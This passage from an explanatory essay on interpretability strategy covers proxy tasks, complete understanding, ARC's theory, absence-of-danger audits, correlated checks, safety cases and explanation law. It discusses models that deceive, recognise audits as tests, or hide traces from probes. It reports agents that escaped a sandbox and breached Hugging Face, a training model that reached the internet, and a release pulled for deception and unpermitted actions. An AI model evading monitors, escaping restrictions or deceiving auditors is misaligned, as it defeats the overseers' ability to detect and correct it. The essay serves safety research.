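2. Knowing the model's mechanisms would make it much easier to tell the two apart.
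3. If developers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on later models, or at least they will have some warning before it fails.
4. Researchers can measure their progress towards complete understanding.
5. The goal is therefore worth pursuing, even though it may turn out to be impossible.

Gao supports the second step with an analogy to debugging. Programmers often look for a fault by printing a few values, which gives them a partial and sometimes misleading picture. When they switch to a debugger, which lets them inspect the whole program as it runs, they discover many wrong assumptions at once. The analogy shows why seeing more helps, but a debugger displays variables under the names that programmers gave them, and a network has no such names.

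One reply to Gao is that a model absorbs so much about the world that no human could know it well enough to answer every question about it. Allowing plenty of time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates her answer. She could settle for an answer that is probably right, but self-repair makes even this difficult, and her goal would then look much like the pragmatic one. This is a strong objection to complete understanding as an end point, but not to getting closer to it. The commenter who raised it wants most of this research to continue because it may apply better to very different future models.

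How close researchers need to get is itself in dispute. Suppose that predicting words from their frequencies alone gives a loss of 7, an older model has a loss of 2.1 and a new model has a loss of 2. An explanation that recovers 98% of the new model's improvement over word frequencies has a loss of

7 − 0.98 × (7 − 2) = 2.1

which is no better than the older model. The explanation could therefore leave out everything that makes the new model more dangerous. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, one participant estimated that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about this size, and set the bar for a useful explanation at about 99%. Another replied that GPT-4 was probably better in a few crucial places and not slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could study those places without explaining 99% of everything else.

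The evidence on whether knowledge carries over to later models is mixed. Researchers have found attention heads that continue repeated sequences in models of many sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, so some mechanisms recur. But participants in the dialogue estimated that a simple program for continuing exact repetitions would recover only 10 to 20% of the performance lost by removing such heads. Someone who recognises a mechanism in a new model may still not know most of what it does there.

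Gao describes two kinds of test for explanations of a model. To check descriptions of features, researchers use the descriptions to predict the features' activations, replace the real activations with the predictions, and see whether the model still performs well. To check a circuit, they replace the activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation and again measure performance. Current methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which Gao takes as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress. But researchers can't use a test to compare methods if every method scores zero on it, so they use weaker tests, and a paper that adopts a stricter one tends to look less impressive. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

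A commenter who supports Gao adds that practical methods may become less useful the more developers rely on them. If developers keep changing a model until a probe stops raising alarms, they may end up with a model the probe can't read. A full account of the mechanism might be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause, though nobody has yet shown this on a large model.

### The case for theory as a backup

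Paul Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC* starts from the possibility that the practical methods will fail:

1. There is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By this he means that people could no longer get competitive work from AI systems without the systems taking over.
2. If the methods break down, they may well do so together.
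3. People would then have little time to invent a replacement.
4. ARC's approach is the most promising replacement to prepare in advance.
5. Some people should therefore work on it now, even though it will probably fail.

Christiano presents the figure of 20 to 30% as a guess. One reader considers it far too optimistic because he thinks no method in current use has a real chance of scaling. Christiano replies that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. He also concedes that even if the methods can scale, an AI system might take over because developers applied them badly, so improving how developers apply them may be a better use of many people's time than his own project.

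The argument that safeguards would fail together is plausible but untested. Efforts to shape what models learn would fail if capable models always ended up doing whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training. Monitoring would fail once people could no longer recognise a harmful action even when someone pointed it out. Developers could still detect misalignment in some cases, but might have no way to fix it. If three safeguards each had a 30% chance of failing, all three would fail about 3% of the time if their failures were independent, and 30% of the time if they always failed together for the same reason.

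Christiano and the DeepMind team disagree most directly about whether to wait. When the available proxy tasks are very poor, the team usually recommends waiting for more capable models to provide better ones. Christiano expects that any delay people could secure after a breakdown would last months or years, during which human attention would be scarce and AI-written research often superficial. He also doubts that researchers would learn much from watching methods fail, since a model that hacks a company to earn reward might differ only in ability from one that tries to seize a government. The work on test awareness is some evidence against this second point, because it depended on having a model that showed the problem clearly.

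ARC's approach also faces a general objection. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the interaction between a complex agent and its environment is plausibly irreducible, which means that nobody can predict it with less computation than running it takes. That would rule out shortcuts to predicting each action, but ARC mainly wants to estimate how often something happens. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and ARC's unproven bet is that trained networks allow similar shortcuts. Christiano makes only a modest claim for ARC's work, which he thinks might reduce the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6%, for example, over the next few years.

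### Curiosity and complexity

Some critics think that asking for practical results at all steers researchers away from major discoveries. A commenter on the DeepMind post points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The example of Newton also leaves out the curious people who found nothing important.

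The DeepMind team's own leading example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, gives the critics better evidence. That work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful while looking for one. Here, aiming for a higher rate of misalignment would have been harmful, because the researchers could have found a direction that simply made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind attributes the Anthropic team's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover. Researchers without that access have more reason to set time limits.

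In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability was misguided from the start because networks are complex systems, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or a kilobyte. They argue that compressing a model to roughly a billionth of its size would lose the unusual cases where dangers often arise.

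They also point to disappointing results. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one dataset but responded to quite different sentences in another. Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size works against a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, and it doesn't apply to ARC, whose explanations could be as large as the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". Since then, developers have reported useful results from probes in Gemini and steering in audits of Claude. Both methods use patterns across many neurons, the level Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying. So they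 may be right about reverse-engineering but have underestimated what researchers can do with a model's activations.

### How the approaches compare

The entries on the strength of the claim and on distribution shift describe what each approach would offer if it succeeded.

| | Practical results | Complete understanding | Theory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Days to weeks | Fast on weaker tests, none yet on the strictest | Months or longer |
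| Size of model reached | The largest current models | Mostly small models, with partial accounts of large ones | Random networks and very small trained ones |
| Strength of the claim | The method works on this task and on models like these | This mechanism produces the behaviour, and nothing else in the model matters to it | The model fails at about this rate on a stated range of inputs |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Uncertain outside the conditions tested | High, because the mechanism shows which changes would matter | High, if someone can describe the new inputs |
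| Characteristic failure | The proxy stops tracking the real problem | The explanation leaves out the dangerous part | The method never works on realistic models |

The division into three is too simple, since Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations. Their ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Orientation | What researchers do | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
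|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Use whatever works on proxy tasks | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Seek complete mechanistic understanding | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and representations form during training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict what a model will learn, and change it | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
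| Automated | Have AI systems find and describe features and circuits | Short | Medium | Low |

Developmental research tests mathematical theory on real training runs, so it is neither purely theoretical nor purely experimental. Research on the training process can be pragmatic or ambitious, and it may prevent a problem that other researchers would otherwise have to find. In one case, researchers filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning such material after 10,000 steps of further training on it.

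Automation could help with any of these goals. Weight-sparse models combine a practical design change with the aim of complete understanding. The six orientations do not include a separate category for ARC's programme either, and Christiano considers the ambitious approach quite similar to his own.

### Disagreements about facts and about time

Experiments could settle some of the factual disagreements. To test whether proxy tasks track later problems, researchers could rank several methods on one generation of models and see whether the ranking holds on the next. To test whether knowledge carries over, they could use an explanation of one model to predict how interventions will affect its successor. It is harder to test safely whether safeguards fail together, but researchers could check whether the models that evade one also tend to evade the others.

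Other disagreements depend on how much time is left before AGI. Nanda's team thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years to favour work that would be useful by then. The commenter who supports Gao would call a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. These standards are closer than they look if AI speeds up research. If research continued at its present pace for one year and then ran five times faster for two, those three years would produce eleven years of work at the present pace. The case for complete understanding therefore depends partly on how soon AI can do this kind of research, and on whether people could check it.

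Short timelines can also favour theoretical work. Christiano wants to develop theory now because he expects there will be too little time to develop it after existing methods fail. Someone who agreed with him about the risk of failure but expected decades of warning would have less reason to start today.

Even people who agreed about the facts and the dates might divide researchers between the approaches differently, because some would accept a 10% chance of a large benefit and others would prefer a smaller but more likely one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, so moving ten of them to another approach would be a substantial change.

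## Showing that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour

Whichever approach researchers take, developers will eventually ask them whether a model is safe to release. To say yes, they need to claim that the model has no dangerous behaviour or goal of a given kind. Absence claims like this are much harder to support than discoveries.

A single discovery of dangerous behaviour can be enough to stop a release, even if the developer doesn't understand the rest of the model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how likely the auditor was to find the danger if it existed.

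Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has the danger, and d the probability that the audit would find it if so. If we ignore false alarms, then

P(danger | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table shows the result when p is 10%.

| Chance that the audit would find the danger | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
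| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An auditor can estimate d by planting problems in other models, but natural problems may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

### What an absence claim needs

For a clean result from an interpretability tool to support an absence claim, five things have to be true:

1. The danger leaves a trace inside the model.
2. The method covers the part of the model where the trace lies.
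3. Someone recognises the trace as a sign of danger.
4. Training has not pushed the trace out of view.
5. The result holds for inputs that the audit did not include.

If each of these has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, then d is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A clean audit would then lower a 10% risk only to about 4.4%.

There is good evidence that some dangers can be detected inside a model. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda describes models that users had tricked into helping with harmful requests. Probes could still detect from the models' earlier layers that the requests were harmful, but the trick had stopped this information from leading to a refusal.

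Deception may not leave such a simple trace. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that calling a model strategically deceptive attributes beliefs and desires to it, whereas interpretability researchers have mostly described algorithms. Nanda also notes that deception might emerge from many simple rules. For example, an AI sales assistant might have learned to mention strengths first, keep answers short and avoid upsetting customers. Together these habits could hide a product's defect, even though no part of the model represents an intention to hide it. A model might also form a harmful plan only after the audit, in a situation the auditors never created.

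Current methods cover only a small part of a large model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, and if each feature is a separate concept, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

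In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asks whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. One commenter replies that someone who understood 99.9% could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception hidden there. Nobody would then have to prove that the remaining 0.1% was harmless. Another commenter objects that explanations so far account for roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A third doubts that researchers "understand" a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, since the exact values of its features could carry information that nobody has noticed. Parts that each make sense could also combine in unexpected ways.

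Recognising a trace takes a great deal of work. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million features would need about 250 years of full-time work. Developers therefore have AI systems label features, which adds another source of error. Even good labels may not be enough. In AuditBench, the investigator missed a model's cheating even though the autoencoder had found closely related features.

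Training can pressure a model to hide the traces that developers look for, so a check that developers also use in training becomes weaker evidence. Developers can reserve some checks for audits only. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that internal evidence could have an advantage here. Companies put far more effort into shaping what a chatbot says than academic researchers put into their test models, so a chatbot's words may reveal less about it than its activations do.

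Even ordinary attempts to remove something from a model can leave it in place. Nanda describes researchers who edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had changed what it knew. Later work suggested that the edit had instead overridden the old fact with a very strong new one. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome". Nanda thinks that much of the research on making models forget dangerous knowledge similarly only suppresses it. This matters for claims that a model lacks such knowledge, because undoing the suppression is easier than teaching the model the knowledge again.

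The evidence that probes work on new inputs is mixed. Training a probe on more varied text often makes it more reliable, but one of Google DeepMind's probes missed almost every attack inside a very long prompt. Behavioural tests can also miss problems that appear only on new inputs. Formal estimates might overcome this weakness, but they don't yet work on realistic models. Results from one model may also not hold for newer ones. Nanda expects future models to keep representing many concepts as directions, but he wouldn't be surprised if reasoning models represented deception differently from earlier ones.

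### Nanda's doubts and Amodei's hopes

In his post, Nanda explains why he no longer accepts a common argument for interpretability. The argument is that only interpretability can show whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

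Several of his reasons concern the five requirements above. He adds that researchers have no ground truth for what happens inside a model, so it is hard to know how much they have understood. Models also seem to contain a "long tail" of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the tidier part of the model, but he can't be sure.

He concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks interpretability could help show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to find misalignment is little evidence that the model is aligned. In the interview, he compares a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you.

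The argument is convincing about current tools, but the prediction that no future method will be reliable enough is weaker, as Nanda acknowledges. A change in how developers build models could make them easier to interpret, and large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries he can't foresee.

Amodei is more hopeful. He wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem through training and scan again, much as doctors use MRI. The second scan would be informative only if they kept it separate from the training. In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. He also said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he worried that very powerful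 AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

Nanda and Amodei disagree less than they appear to, and mainly about how reliable an interpretability scan could become. Nanda acknowledges that Amodei never quite claimed that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. A scan that finds most problems would be extremely useful even if a clean result didn't rule out a particular danger.

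By late 2026, Anthropic was using translated activations and steering in its audits, but it still based its overall judgements mainly on simulated audits and on monitoring of real use. Its 2027 deadline had not yet arrived, and Amodei's longer forecast extends to between 2030 and 2035. Since his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda has commented cautiously on the Jacobian lens and on the claim that most neurons are readable, which suggests that he remains sceptical. The evidence so far fits his view of claims that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour better than the idea of a diagnostic scan, although interpretability has become more useful for investigating problems, as Amodei hoped.

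### When several imperfect checks add up

If no single check is reliable enough, developers can use several. Nanda compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes line up. He argues that even an inaccurate interpretability tool helps if it tends to fail in different cases from the other checks.

Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of these models, or 0.1%. But some dangerous models might be of a kind that evades every check. Let e be the share of dangerous models that are of this kind, and assume that failures are independent for the rest. If each check still misses 10% overall, its miss rate m for the rest satisfies

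e + (1 − e)m = 0.1

and the share of dangerous models that n checks all miss is

e + (1 − e)mⁿ

| Share of dangerous models that evade every check | Missed by all of three checks | Missed by all of six checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

If the share is 5%, the three checks together miss about 50 times as many dangerous models as they would if their failures were independent, and adding three more similar checks hardly helps.

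Checks may fail together for several reasons. If a model recognises a simulated audit as a test and behaves well in it, its actions, written reasoning and activations may all look harmless. If one of its personas doesn't believe that it has a hidden goal, both a lie detector and a direct question may miss the goal. Checks can also share blind spots if researchers develop them on the same planted problems, or use models from the same family to judge the results. Dykstra (2026) similarly argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that when AI agents check software, two models with the same prompts, tools, data and organisational incentives are not really independent checks.

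The relatively low correlation between Anthropic's probe and its classifier supports combining different kinds of check. But no tool helped much with the hardest models in AuditBench, which suggests that different tools tend to fail on the same models, although the investigator's own weaknesses could also explain this result.

Researchers could measure how much the methods' failures cluster by running several methods on the same planted problems and counting how many problems all of them miss. With 1,000 problems and three methods that each miss 100, we would expect about one joint miss if the failures were independent. Fifty would be strong evidence against independence. The result would still depend on how closely the planted problems resembled natural ones.

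Using more checks also produces more false alarms, and developers who respond by raising the thresholds will miss more dangerous models.

### Safety cases

Someone has to combine the results of these checks into a decision. In other industries, engineers do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can see which claims the conclusion depends on.

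*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. Developers can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

The argument from trustworthiness depends most directly on the claim that the model has no hidden dangerous behaviour, and interpretability would have to supply much of the evidence if the model might behave differently in tests. An argument from inability could use interpretability to check that a model isn't hiding its abilities. For an argument from control, developers can use a probe as a monitor and don't need to show that the model has no harmful goals. A control researcher who commented on Nanda's post prefers this kind of argument because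 it can hold even if the model is deceptive.

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for training as well as deployment, because a model can cause harm before its release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, since new abilities make AI systems hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear power stations. Thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

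By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies heavily on security and isolation during training because it can't yet rely fully on a model's alignment. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their restrictions. Its argument that training is safe therefore depends mainly on control.

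According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, interpretability contributes to the monitoring through activation probes, which form the first layer. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should intervene. When OpenAI replayed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when they had originally breached Hugging Face's systems.

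The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it strengthened its monitoring. A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed or how many incidents the system missed.

### Accountable partial understanding

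A safety case can look complete without stating what is still unknown. Writing about the security of AI agents in October 2026, Dykstra proposed a standard for handling such gaps. He argues that full understanding is unavailable and that organisations should aim for "accountable partial understanding", which means stating the limits of their knowledge and making someone responsible for them. He sets six conditions for this. The table applies them to a hypothetical probe for detecting sabotage by a coding agent, although Dykstra doesn't discuss methods for reading a model's activations.

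| Condition | What it would mean for the probe |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The result covers one version of the agent writing Python, and assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks |
| Inspectable evidence | An outside auditor can rerun the probe on recorded activations |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager decides whether to accept the remaining risk |
| Visible residual unknowns | The report lists the programming languages and long tasks that nobody tested |
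| Actionability | An alarm pauses the agent and tells an engineer what to inspect |
| Temporal maintenance | The result expires when developers retrain the agent |

Dykstra also proposes testing whether the conditions hold in practice. An auditor could pick a claim and try to trace it to its evidence, its assumptions and the person responsible. The auditor could also change the agent's model or tools and measure how long the organisation takes to notice that an earlier result no longer applies.

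This standard would make an absence claim more precise. "We found no sabotage" would become "we found no sabotage in these tasks using this probe, and nobody has tested the following cases". Someone deciding whether to use the agent for an untested task would then know that the audit gave her little reassurance. The standard wouldn't make the claim true, and Dykstra acknowledges that it can't eliminate unknown dangers.

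### Decisions about patients and borrowers

People refused a loan or given a diagnosis usually want to know whether that one decision was right. They can get a useful answer even if nobody can rule out every hidden behaviour in the model. Researchers disagree about whether that answer should come from an explanation or from evidence of accuracy.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can understand directly. She argues that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with a credit model 90% of the time, a rejected borrower can't tell whether her case is in the 10% where they disagree. Rudin also argues that simple models are often just as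 accurate when the data consist of meaningful categories, such as income and payment history. One such model used three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone would be arrested again, and was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that reliable evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that medical theories that sounded convincing have often turned out to be wrong. He wants regulators to require evidence of accuracy for each use and to discourage uses that nobody has validated.

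The two positions conflict only when the interpretable model is less accurate. If a simple credit model performs as well as a complex one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the complex one. If a complex system finds tumours that simpler ones miss, a good clinical trial seems a better reason to use it than an explanation of how it works. But the trial has to test the decision that doctors will make. A test on past records would not have done this for the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

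Neither position solves the problem of hidden behaviour in language models. Nobody can yet build a fully interpretable model with comparable abilities. Validation works for a medical device partly because the device doesn't detect the trial and change its behaviour. It also works best for errors common enough to appear during the trial.

The law sometimes requires an explanation no matter how accurate a model is. Amodei notes that this prevents lenders from using opaque models for some mortgage decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision.

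The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and use the output properly. High-risk systems include most that assess people's creditworthiness and many AI medical devices. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers credit scoring, but generally not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device.

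The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act with an original start date of 2 August 2026. Because it applies only to high-risk systems, it is unclear whether people can rely on it before the postponed rules take effect.

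A bank could meet its duty under Article 86 of the EU AI Act by explaining one refused loan, without showing whether the model has any hidden dangerous behaviour. The Act deals with that problem separately, by requiring providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them and reduce those risks. This duty has applied since August 2025, but providers don't have to use interpretability to meet it.
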